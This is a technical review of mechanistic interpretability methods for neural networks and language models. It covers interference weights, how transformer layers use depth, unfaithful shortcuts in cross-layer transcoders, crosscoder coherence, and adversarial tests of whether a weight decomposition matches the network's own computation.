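Even when all the features are known, some connections between them serve no purpose. Suppose a network should pass on the three features from the earlier example unchanged. Each feature should then have a connection of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. But the features go through two dimensions, so the actual connections are the dot products of their arrows, which are 1 between a feature and itself and −½ between different features. The six connections of −½ are interference weights, which exist only because the features overlap.

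In this example the interference weights are easy to recognise because we know what the network is supposed to do. Olah and colleagues consider two general definitions of interference, either the difference between a network's weights and the ideal ones or the weights that don't lower the loss. They also trained pairs of toy networks from different random starts, and the useful weights tended to match across each pair while the interference weights did not. Size alone can't separate the two kinds of weight, because in a more realistic toy model some interference weights are larger than some useful ones.

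In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson found such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. When the model is completing "ACETYLCHOLINE" and has reached "IN", the largest direct connection from "IN" promotes the token "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make the model's predictions worse. It has very little effect, because other connections nearly always outweigh it.

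Researchers scored each connection on effectiveness, the size of its effect on the model's predictions, and helpfulness, how much removing it raises the loss. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3, and removing the least effective 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1.

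That still leaves about 50 million connections for a model with 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, 48 percent of connections helped on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much, and suspect that the tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. They think better units would allow almost all the connections to be removed.

I think a decomposition can leave out interference weights if it is meant to explain what training built, but not if it is meant to predict failures on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues call these weights real because they are part of what the network does, and mention the hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. They still think alignment research can probably ignore the weights, though they aren't fully convinced.

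Decomposing the weights still requires choosing whether to put any interference in the pieces or in a remainder. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between parameter components, because these also pass information through the residual stream. The sensible course is to include the interference in the total but mark it separately from the circuits.

### What each view needs

Neurons can serve as parts only if each circuit uses few of them and researchers allow circuits to overlap. The repaired packing construction gives some reason to expect small circuits, since each additional neuron adds noise. But in the $L^4$ network the meaningful unit is a codeword, and we can learn little from a single neuron with ten or more roles. Treating neurons as parts therefore requires a reliable way to find the neurons that act together.

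A dictionary of learned features has to do more than reconstruct activations well. It also has to contain the features that later layers use, but even random layers make many other features readable. The dictionary's size may have a limit, because Hänni and colleagues estimate that a network can compute with about $d^2$ features, or 17 million for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Interference is a harder problem. All 24 sparse autoencoders that Borobia and colleagues measured had more interference, under the best linear reading, than an equal number of random directions in the same dimension.

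Parameter decomposition requires that the circuits' weights sum, at least approximately, to the network's weights, and that each circuit is unnecessary on enough inputs to be distinguished from the others. The limit on operations makes this possible in principle. A weight that several circuits share unequally would be the hardest case.

Several divisions can be equally correct only if at least two complete accounts fit the same trained network. Hand-designed codewords work as well as learned ones, but this shows only that training could have produced a different code. In the trained network, moving activations from one codeword to another shows which neurons carry which input. The single weight that doubles two features is a better example of equally correct divisions, because counting it as one part or two makes no difference to what the network does.

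## Which layers a step of computation belongs to

Each layer of a transformer can use the output of earlier layers, so a model with 80 layers could build up an answer in a long series of steps. It could also use most of its layers to make small corrections that hardly depend on one another. In the first case, a layer boundary would often separate two steps, so it would be a natural place to divide the network. In the second, one step might span ten layers, and a part confined to a single layer would contain only a fragment of that step.

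### How models use their depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested how much later layers depend on earlier ones in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They gave the model school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later outputs a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the model's prediction about as strongly. The second half also had almost no influence on how the model processed later tokens, except for a few layers at the top. Layers in the second half seem mostly to refine the prediction for the current token, largely independently of each other.

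If models solve problems step by step internally, harder problems should make more use of later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues measured the importance $e_l$ of each layer $l$ by its effect on later tokens, and computed a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

If layers 10 and 20 are equally important and no others matter, the score is 15. If layer 20 is three times as important as layer 10, it is 17.5. The score did not rise with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions or with the difficulty of competition maths problems. In an arithmetic example, every number, including those used only in later steps, stayed important until about the middle of the model.

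This is weaker evidence against step-by-step computation than it may seem. The researchers used 20 questions per level, and an average can hide a sequence of steps. A question the model answers in one step at layer 15 gets the same score as one it answers in two steps at layers 10 and 20. Other experiments do show intermediate steps. In one, Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which changed the capital the model named. A model could easily find a state and then its capital in the first half of its layers.

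To see what a deeper model does with its extra layers, Csordás and colleagues also trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer halfway through the small model best predicted one about halfway through the large model. The larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers.

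Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, found the same stretching in a case where the steps are known. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar. The best way to predict the next token is to work up through the grammar's levels and then back down, in seven sequential steps. Giving the transformer more than seven layers only stretched these steps across them. However, a shortcut solves this kind of grammar in five steps, and the trained models resembled one solution or the other depending on their training data.

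Training may also determine whether harder problems use more layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on maths problems, the models used later layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning a Llama model on such problems mostly did not have this effect.

### What layers produce only together

A layer can be important without depending on the layers before it. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the dependence itself. Let $h$ be the residual stream before layer $i$, and let $g_i(h)$ be what that layer adds. The joint effect of layer $i$ and a later layer $j$ is

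$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h).$$

The first term is what layer $j$ writes after layer $i$ has run, and the second is what layer $j$ writes if layer $i$ is skipped. Suppose layer $i$ turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and layer $j$ turns "Texas" into "Austin". Without layer $i$, layer $j$ has no "Texas" to turn into "Austin", so the joint effect is everything layer $j$ writes about Austin.

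By contrast, the joint effect can be zero in the earlier example of cross-layer superposition, where layers 6 and 9 each contribute part of "Texas". This happens if layer 9 would have written its part regardless of layer 6, even though the complete feature needs both layers. The measure therefore detects layers that use each other's results, but not layers that only contribute separate parts of the same feature.

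For a larger set of layers $T$, Kim and Lim run every subset $S$ and skip the other layers in the set. With $F^S(h)$ for the resulting state, the joint effect is

$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |S|}\, F^S(h).$$

For three layers, one starts with the result of all three, subtracts the result of each pair, adds back the result of each single layer and subtracts the input. This leaves only what requires all three. Kim and Lim then divide the length of this vector by the length of what the last layer writes. Their averages for Pythia-6.9B rose during training at every size of set:

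| Neighbouring layers in the set | Before training | At the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 |

The other six models showed the same rise. These numbers can exceed 1, so they are not shares of the last layer's work. For six layers, the sum combines 32 versions of the last layer's output and is small only if they nearly cancel. The growth within each row is therefore more informative than the differences between rows.

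Kim and Lim also subtracted the joint effect from the residual stream while the model was running. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint effect of three layers multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 809. Removing a random vector of the same length only doubled it. Removing the joint effect raised perplexity more in all 35 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. For four layers in Amber-7B, it multiplied perplexity by 1.1, compared with 1.04 for the random vector. A random vector is a weak control because, in thousands of dimensions, it will mostly miss the directions that later layers use. Skipping layers can also put the remaining ones in states that don't occur in normal use.

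These results fit fairly well with those of Csordás and colleagues. In Pythia-410M, the strongest joint effects were among fairly early layers. Deleting layers 5 to 8 raised perplexity from 35 to almost 16,000, while deleting layers 18 to 21 raised it to 156. Both studies suggest that earlier layers build on each other more than later ones do. But Kim and Lim measured only neighbouring layers on ordinary text, so their results don't show whether a harder question involves a longer chain.

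### Similar states and busy layers

A third measure could suggest that models hardly use their depth at all. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar the residual stream is after different layers. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the states after layers $i$ and $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the effective depth of a model with $L$ layers is one divided by the average similarity over all pairs, counting each layer's pair with itself:

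$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}}.$$

The effective depth is $L$ if the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same up to rotation and scale. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and an effective depth of about 1.5.

It would be a mistake to conclude that one or two layers do all the work. The residual stream is a running sum, so the state after layer 20 still contains everything that the first ten layers wrote. Suppose every layer adds something completely new and equally large. The similarity between the states after layers 10 and 20 is then 10/20, or one half, and the effective depth of the whole model is

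$$F_L = \frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

For 32 layers this is 1.94, and it stays below 2 however many layers there are.

Fifteen of the 16 language models that Gahtan and colleagues tested fell 20 to 44 percent below this reference value, mainly because different layers write similar vectors to the stream. These layers can still be useful, since a small change to the stream can matter a great deal to a later layer. Models with random weights also had an effective depth of the same order, so the measure mostly reflects how the architecture accumulates vectors. Kim and Lim found weaker joint effects between layers with more similar states, but the correlation ranged from −0.66 to only −0.19 across their seven models. Similarity is therefore a poor guide to where one step ends and another begins.

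### Copies and separate steps

A feature shared by several layers may need one part or several, depending on what the layers do with it. The table shows four possibilities for two layers.

| What the layers do | What layer 9 writes if it cannot read layer 6's output | Parts in a good division |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 writes "Texas", and layer 9 leaves it alone | Nothing about Texas, as before | One |
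| Each layer writes a share of "Texas" independently | The same share | One |
| Layer 6 writes "Texas", and layer 9 strengthens it | Less of "Texas" | One or two |
| Layer 6 writes "Texas", and layer 9 uses it to write "Austin" | No "Austin" | Two |

Separate dictionaries for each layer tend to produce too many parts in the first three cases. SAEs make copies of a feature that merely stays in the stream. Transcoders avoid these copies, but they still need a new latent wherever a layer strengthens the feature. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that the per-layer transcoder graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced them all with latents in layer 1.

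This makes graphs shorter and more robust. If one dictionary in a chain of seven has failed to learn a Copenhagen latent, the path breaks there and nobody can trace it back to the word "Copenhagen". But with per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two groups then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here if the original model works this way.

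### Why a penalty can favour skipping a step

This happens because a CLT latent can write to later layers. Suppose a model uses layer 5 to get from Dallas to Texas and layer 19 to get from Texas to Austin. Per-layer transcoders would describe this with two latents, one that reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas" at layer 5, and one that reads "Texas" and writes "Austin" at layer 19. A CLT can instead use a single latent that reads "Dallas" at layer 5 and writes "Texas" to the output of layer 5 and "Austin" to the output of layer 19. Both MLP outputs are correct, but in the CLT's description "Austin" no longer depends on "Texas".

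The usual sparsity penalty is smaller for one latent that writes to two layers than for two latents that each write to one. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's decoder vectors. If each decoder vector has length 1, the joined vector has length √2, or 1.41, while two separate latents have a total length of 2. For $n$ layers, the total length is $\sqrt n$ with one latent and $n$ with $n$ latents. The tanh function in the penalty widens the gap. With activations and the constant $c$ equal to 1, the penalty is tanh(1.41), or 0.89, for one latent and 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52, for two. Designs that instead limit the number of active latents don't penalize extra decoder vectors.

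The shortcut is limited because a latent can use only the information available at its own layer. If attention brings in the word "capital" after layer 5, a layer-5 latent cannot respond to it and would have to write "Austin" whenever Dallas came up, which would be wrong for most text. The shortcut therefore works best where the early layers already contain everything that determines the result, as they may in text that the model has memorised.

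### A Boolean circuit that lost its second layer

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the effect in a network with known steps. The network computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)" for inputs that are 1 or −1, using two layers. The first has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

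Either $e$ or $f$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ, and either $g$ or $h$ is 1 when $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has one neuron, which computes

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected pairs that did not differ. The CLT thus represented two consecutive steps as two separate calculations from the input. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but kept the second step.

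The CLT's table is right on every input, but it describes a different mechanism from the real network's. Removing the neuron $i$ from the real network leaves nothing to write the answer, and changing $e$ before the second layer reads it can change the answer too. In the CLT's account, the answer doesn't depend on $e$. The table and the network could also give different outputs on new inputs. If $a$ is 3, $b$ is −1 and $c$ equals $d$, the real network has $e = 3$ and outputs 2, although the second pair doesn't differ. Nothing in the CLT's training makes its table output 2 as well.

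A complete lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so its CLT may have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The researchers therefore looked for signs of skipped steps in real models by training both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with the same number of latents per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. We would expect this difference if early latents in the CLT do work that belongs to later layers, but it would also appear if the CLT were only removing copies of persisting features.

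They then compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the output, whereas with a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. But different groups had trained these two sets of dictionaries, so some of the difference may come from the training. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs for Qwen3-8B, by contrast, most middle layers had more than an equal share of the active latents.

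The most detailed evidence concerns the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In per-layer transcoders, some late-layer latents fired on lists of present-tense verbs, and other latents promoted forms of "sell". The verb-list latents also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, so they were not specific to the licence. Suppressing the verb-list latents made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and also changed the verb form in an invented licence.

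The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb latents. Its graph connected "sell" mainly to latents in the first two layers, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph suggests that the model also uses general grammar, which would matter for predicting how it continues a licence it has never seen. The suppression experiment is good evidence that the grammatical information exists and affects the output, but it doesn't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. Nobody knows the true circuit, and per-layer transcoders can also show structure that the model doesn't have.

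This work began as a one-week project and did not test the most obvious fix, which is to add up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors instead of joining them into one long vector. In the Dallas example, the single latent would then have a total length of 2, the same as two latents. But if the tanh function still applied to that total, the single latent's penalty would be tanh(2), or 0.96, compared with 1.52 for two latents. The single latent loses this advantage only if the tanh applies to each decoder vector separately.

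Another fix would be to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer limit would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400 and prevent the jump from layer 5 to layer 19. It would still allow shorter jumps, and a feature that persists through the whole model would again need several latents.

### What supports the CLT

Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text and matching every layer's output will keep the CLT close to the model, but they don't claim that reconstruction guarantees the right mechanism. They check the result with interventions. For pairs of latents, they compared the earlier latent's influence on the later one in the graph with the effect of ablating the earlier latent in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predict fairly well which latents affect which others.

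This check would not necessarily reveal a skipped step, because removing the Dallas latent weakens "Austin" whether or not the path goes through "Texas". A better test is to change the intermediate result and leave its source alone. If replacing "Texas" with "California" after layer 5 changes the answer to "Sacramento", the model uses the state as an intermediate step. If the model went straight from Dallas to Austin, as the single latent implies, the answer would stay "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku after finding the Texas step with a CLT. So CLTs can keep intermediate steps in a large language model, at least in some cases.

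The unfaithfulness study proposes a similar test for deciding whether layers build a feature together or in sequence. Researchers would remove the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input while leaving it in the stream for the rest of the network. The later layer's output should remain if both layers contribute shares of one feature, but disappear if the later layer transforms an intermediate result. The direction of the output is another clue, since strengthening "Texas" adds more of the same direction, while deriving "Austin" adds a new one.

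For now, it is sensible to use a cross-layer transcoder to remove obvious repetition and to check important paths with per-layer transcoders. When the two differ on a step, intervening on that step can show whether the model uses it.

### Crosscoders that mostly read one or two layers

Crosscoders are meant to find features that several layers share, but Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that most crosscoder latents depend on very few layers. They trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight points in each of four small language models and measured how evenly each latent depended on the eight points.

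One measure is the sum of a latent's decoder lengths at the eight points, divided by the largest of them. It is 8 if all the lengths are equal and 1 if all but one are zero. Crosscoder latents scored above 7 on average, so they seemed to span nearly all the layers. Demou and colleagues then hid one layer at a time from the encoder and measured the relative change in each latent's activation. If $S_i^\ell$ is the average change in latent $i$ when layer $\ell$ is hidden, its functional coherence is

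$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

For example, if hiding one layer changes the activation by 90 percent and hiding any one of the other seven changes it by 10 percent, the score is 1.6/0.9, or about 1.8. Crosscoder latents averaged about 2. They write to nearly every layer but get most of their information from one or two.

Demou and colleagues made two changes. First, they stopped learning a separate vector for each latent at each layer and built all the vectors from shared parts. Coordinate $j$ of latent $i$'s vector at layer $\ell$ became

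$$D_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell),$$

where $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_\ell$ are small matrices for the coordinate, the latent and the layer, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. Second, they hid each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5 percent during training, but still required it to reconstruct every layer. With eight layers, at least one was missing for about a third of tokens, so a latent that relied on a single layer would sometimes fail.

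In Pythia-410M, average functional coherence doubled only when the researchers combined both changes. The Gemma 2 2B results show how the changes affected quality. The last column is the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, for classifying texts with the latents.

| Dictionary for Gemma 2 2B | Reconstruction error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs for single layers | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 |
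| Shared parts only | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| Shared parts and hidden layers | 2.07 | 73.0 |

The version with both changes also had 3,319 latents with a recognisable meaning, compared with 405 in the ordinary crosscoder. These counts rely on a language model, which Demou and colleagues concede is not always reliable. Latents with high coherence responded to concepts such as US states, while those with the lowest coherence detected digits or punctuation.

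It is less clear that greater coherence improved the dictionary. Sharing parts improved classification most but did not raise coherence by itself. Hiding layers then lowered the F1 score in all four models. Each result comes from a single training run. Hiding layers also rewards latents for using several layers, so it will raise coherence whether or not the network builds its features across layers.

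A latent that reads only one layer can be a good detector of a feature that persists across layers. If layer 6 writes "Texas" and the feature stays in the residual stream, one reading after layer 6 is enough to predict that the feature will be there after layer 9. Functional coherence shows where a dictionary gets its information, but the network may have built the feature differently. To find features that layers build jointly, looking at what each layer adds would be more informative than looking at the running sum.

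### Joining pieces of the weights

Stochastic and adversarial parameter decomposition divide a network's weights into subcomponents that each belong to one matrix, so none can skip a layer. But they split a step that spans layers into several subcomponents, and researchers have to decide which ones belong together.

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* groups subcomponents whose causal importances are correlated across inputs. It builds a graph whose edges are the Pearson correlations between pairs of subcomponents, then finds groups with spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues applied to neurons. The method recovered the known circuits in synthetic models. In small language models, it found groups spanning several layers that seemed to track important entities or verb tense. These interpretations are based on the texts that activate each group most strongly,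 and the paper presents the groups as hypotheses for later causal tests.

Correlation works well when all the pieces of a circuit are used only by that circuit, but reuse weakens it. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions about capitals, 50 mention a city in Texas and 10 of those mention Dallas. The piece that turns "Dallas" into "Texas" matters on 10 questions, and the piece that turns "Texas" into "Austin" matters on all 50. Their correlation is only 0.44, although the first always feeds the second. A clustering that puts every piece in exactly one group also has to assign the "Texas"-to-"Austin" piece to a single city or merge all the Texas cities into one group.

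Pieces that are almost always active are harder still. Bushnaq and colleagues' previous-token mechanism uses two subcomponents that are active on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. If we treat importance as either on or off, the correlation between them cannot exceed 0.24, even if the second is active every time the first is. The pair would therefore look weakly related, although ablation shows that the two work together.

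Description length offers another criterion. One can describe each input by listing the groups it needs, and choose the grouping that makes the whole description shortest. With about 1,000 groups, naming one takes 10 bits. If two pieces are both active on $n$ inputs, merging them saves about $10n$ bits. But if one of them is also active alone on $m$ inputs, the merged group brings in an unneeded piece each time. With a cost of $\alpha$ bits for every active piece, merging pays off when

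$$10n > \alpha m.$$

For $n = 100$ and $m = 400$, it is worthwhile if $\alpha$ is 1 but not if $\alpha$ is 5. The criterion makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose $\alpha$.

Both criteria can miss circuits whose steps happen at different tokens. A model may compute the state at the word "Dallas" and the capital at the end of the question, after attention has moved the result there. If the method compares importances one token at a time, the two pieces of the circuit are never active together. In questions of 20 tokens where each piece is active at one token, their correlation is about −0.05, so they look unrelated.

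Comparing whole prompts would detect this pair, but it would also join pieces that respond to unrelated parts of the same text. A more direct approach would be to follow the attention heads from the first token to the second and test whether removing the first piece changes what the second receives. This requires tracing the computation as well as recording which pieces are active, and a large model has too many pairs to test them all.

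## How to test that a division matches the network's own computation

Researchers can test a single connection in a supposed circuit by removing one piece and checking what the next piece receives. Testing a whole division is harder because most tests compare outputs, and parts unrelated to how a network computes can still reproduce its output perfectly.

### A lookup table with perfect outputs

Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a deliberately useless decomposition. For every input $x$ in the training data, make up a component $\theta_x$, a set of weights with which the network gives the right output on $x$. Count this component as needed on $x$ and on no other input. Then add one more component, which never counts as needed, to make the total equal the original weights $\theta$:

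$$\theta_{\text{rest}} = \theta - \sum_x \theta_x.$$

A division can be just a list of memorised answers even if its components add up to the network, each input needs only one of them, and the output is always right. Someone could make such a list without looking inside the network, and we can't learn from it what the network does with a new input.

The smallest example is a network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input. Suppose the training data contain only the inputs 1 and 3. Each input gets its own component, and both components must be 2 to give the right answer. These add up to 4, so the remaining component must be −2 to bring the sum back to the original weight.

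| Components switched on | Total weight | Output for the input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The one for input 1 | 2 | 2 (correct) |
| All three | 2 | 2 (correct) |
| The ones for inputs 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The one for input 1 and the remainder | 0 | 0 |

The decomposition passes if one removes all or none of the unneeded components, but fails if one removes only some. To pass in every case, the component for input 3 would have to have no effect on input 1, which is possible only if its weight is zero. The simplest division that passes is a single component with weight 2 that both inputs need, which is also the right description of the network. In larger networks, the same requirement stops a decomposition from splitting a general mechanism into many specialised copies.

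It also makes it possible to combine explanations. Let $S_1$ be the set of components that explains the output on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set for $x_2$. Any component that is only in $S_2$ is unneeded on $x_1$, so switching it on should do no harm there:

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big).$$

The same holds for $x_2$ with the roles reversed. Researchers could therefore explain single prompts, merge them into an account of one behaviour, and build up to an account of the whole network. However, merging the two explanations from the lookup table gives a weight of 4, which is wrong on both inputs.

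### Six subcomponents or 150

In a real language model, removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once is a very different test from removing any combination of them. After "The princess lost", the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They started with the subcomponents that mattered anywhere on the prompt "The princess lost her crown." and looked for the few needed for this prediction. Ordinary masking required a good prediction only when the unneeded subcomponents were all off. Adversarial masking also required one under random masks and under masks that a four-step search chose to do as much damage as possible.

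| Pruning method | Subcomponents left | "her" with the rest off | "her" with random masks | "her" with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial masking | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that a princess is female from the position of "princess" to the position of "lost", through an attention layer. Removing the last of these four from the full model makes "his" the most likely next word. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The strongest pathways in the larger graph are almost the same, and the six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". So the small graph captures some of the model's own computation.

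It leaves out the subcomponents that suppress other predictions. This explains why the six are more confident than the full model, and why the probability of "her" falls almost to zero when the search switches on a harmful selection of the rest. The six are enough to produce the word, but this doesn't show that the others are irrelevant to the prediction. Pruning with random masks left 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" under adversarial masks again fell below 0.0005.

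A test on the full model helps answer the possible objection that a search for the worst combination creates a situation that never occurs in normal use. The bracket example, in which the model closes "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547, is better evidence because it includes such a test. In the full model, removing the graph's subcomponents for the output of the layer 1 attention block lowered this probability to 0.015. In the graph, removing them lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masks but left it at about 1 under ordinary masking, so ordinary masking would have classed subcomponents that the model depends on as unneeded.

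The graph of 150 subcomponents is not complete either, since 0.443 is less than 0.586 and the attack had only four steps. A similar graph for "The prince lost his crown." has 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them are also in the first graph at the same positions. Ordinary masking again leaves six subcomponents. When the model runs the princess prompt with only the six from the prince prompt, it predicts "his", perhaps because it defaults to male pronouns.

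### What this means for other circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects every method that picks out important parts by masking without an adversarial search, including the methods used in much of the research on circuits. In any network, a set of parts may be sufficient when everything else is turned off, even if the other parts matter in normal use.

The comparison of 6 with 150 comes from a few prompts, one small model and one decomposition, so other circuits may leave out a different share of the relevant parts. Fitting the masks to a single prompt also makes it easy to find a shortcut that works only on that prompt. Most published circuits have to work on many prompts, and mean ablation keeps the other parts at their average values instead of removing their contribution. Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons also scored well on completeness,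 so there is no reason to assume that they miss 96 percent of the relevant parts. But the researchers replaced all the other neurons together, so the test doesn't show whether replacing only some of them would break the circuit.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a way to rule out such failures in small vision models. The method runs a copy of the circuit on one input and the full network on another, then uses the full network's activations in place of everything outside the circuit. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, checks that the circuit's answer stays close to the original for every input the full network could receive within a continuous range. Circuits chosen by sampling could fail after extremely small changes. The test is also fairer than an unrestricted attack in one respect, because the outside activations must be a combination that some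 input in the range would produce. The networks in these experiments are much smaller than language models.

### How much robustness to demand

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) does not fully meet its own standard. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the search for longer on the complete decomposition and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

| Steps of the adversarial search | KL divergence |
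|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is confidently wrong, although the search changed only parts that supposedly don't matter.

However, requiring perfect robustness may be too strict. Suppose a network doesn't use 1,000 of its pieces for a prediction, but because of interference, half of them each raise a word's logit by 0.01 and half lower it by 0.01. The logit is the same whether all of them are on or all are off, and random masks typically change it by about 0.09. But a search that keeps only the pieces that raise the logit increases it by 5, which multiplies the word's odds by about 150. Under a strict test, many of these pieces would count as needed, even though no one would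 say the network uses them to make its prediction.

Interference of this kind differs from one input to the next, so a selection that does damage on one text should do little on another. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same settings for every text in a batch. The figures in the table already reflect this restriction, with 128 texts in the batch, so the divergence of 40.2 is harder to attribute to harmless noise. They suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

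Their practical answer is to ask which ablations someone might realistically make, and on which inputs. For example, to remove a model's knowledge of biology, someone might remove the subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology. The decomposition is robust enough for this if the edited model behaves as before on other texts. Some combination of ablations may still damage the model, but an editor is very unlikely to choose it by accident.

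How faithful a division needs to be can depend on the researcher's purpose, but the result of a test should not, since two researchers with different aims should still measure the same change after the same ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the unused circuits are slightly involved in the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. That may be enough for editing the network but not for predicting rare failures, where small effects could add up. Researchers also need to choose the range of ablations and inputs before they run the test, because almost any decomposition will pass on some range.

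### What an attribution graph leaves out

A complete explanation would be a computational graph that someone could run in the model's place. A graph can contain all the right parts and still fall short of this. The graphs for "her" and the closing bracket show how strongly each subcomponent influenced the others on one prompt, but they don't give the function that turns several inputs into an output, so nobody can calculate the model's prediction from them without running the model.

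The strengths can also be misleading because they come from gradients. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and one subcomponent raises the first token's score by 10, so that the head gives that token 99.995 percent of its attention. A slight change in the score then barely changes the attention, so multiplying the gradient by the subcomponent's contribution gives an influence of only 0.0005. Removing the subcomponent would cut the attention to one half, an effect about 1,000 times larger. Cross-layer transcoder graphs avoid this error by freezing attention, but this leaves the attention unexplained.

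### Errors that each test can miss

Supporters of the four views have mostly relied on different tests, which partly explains why each view can point to good results.

| Test | Parts it has mainly supported | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation of everything else | Neurons | Omitted parts that cancel each other, or whose average value is enough to do their job |
| Reconstruction error in each layer | Learned features | Right activations reached by the wrong steps |
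| Divergence of the final outputs | Pieces of the weights | Wrong internal steps, including errors in one layer that another corrects |
| Agreement between Jacobians | Neurons | Differences that appear only after large changes |
| Interventions on single latents | Learned features | Skipped steps, inactive backups and parts missing from the graph |
| Interchange interventions | Several equally correct divisions | Differences that none of the chosen swaps reveal |
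| Adversarial ablation | Pieces of the weights | Harmful combinations that the search doesn't find, and pieces that are larger than necessary |

Reconstruction error and output divergence can lead to opposite conclusions. Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons, with an added linear map, reconstructed activations worse than transcoders but preserved predictions better. Reconstruction error gives a large part of the activations the same weight whether or not later layers use it. Output divergence avoids this problem, but it can hide cases where one layer compensates for another.

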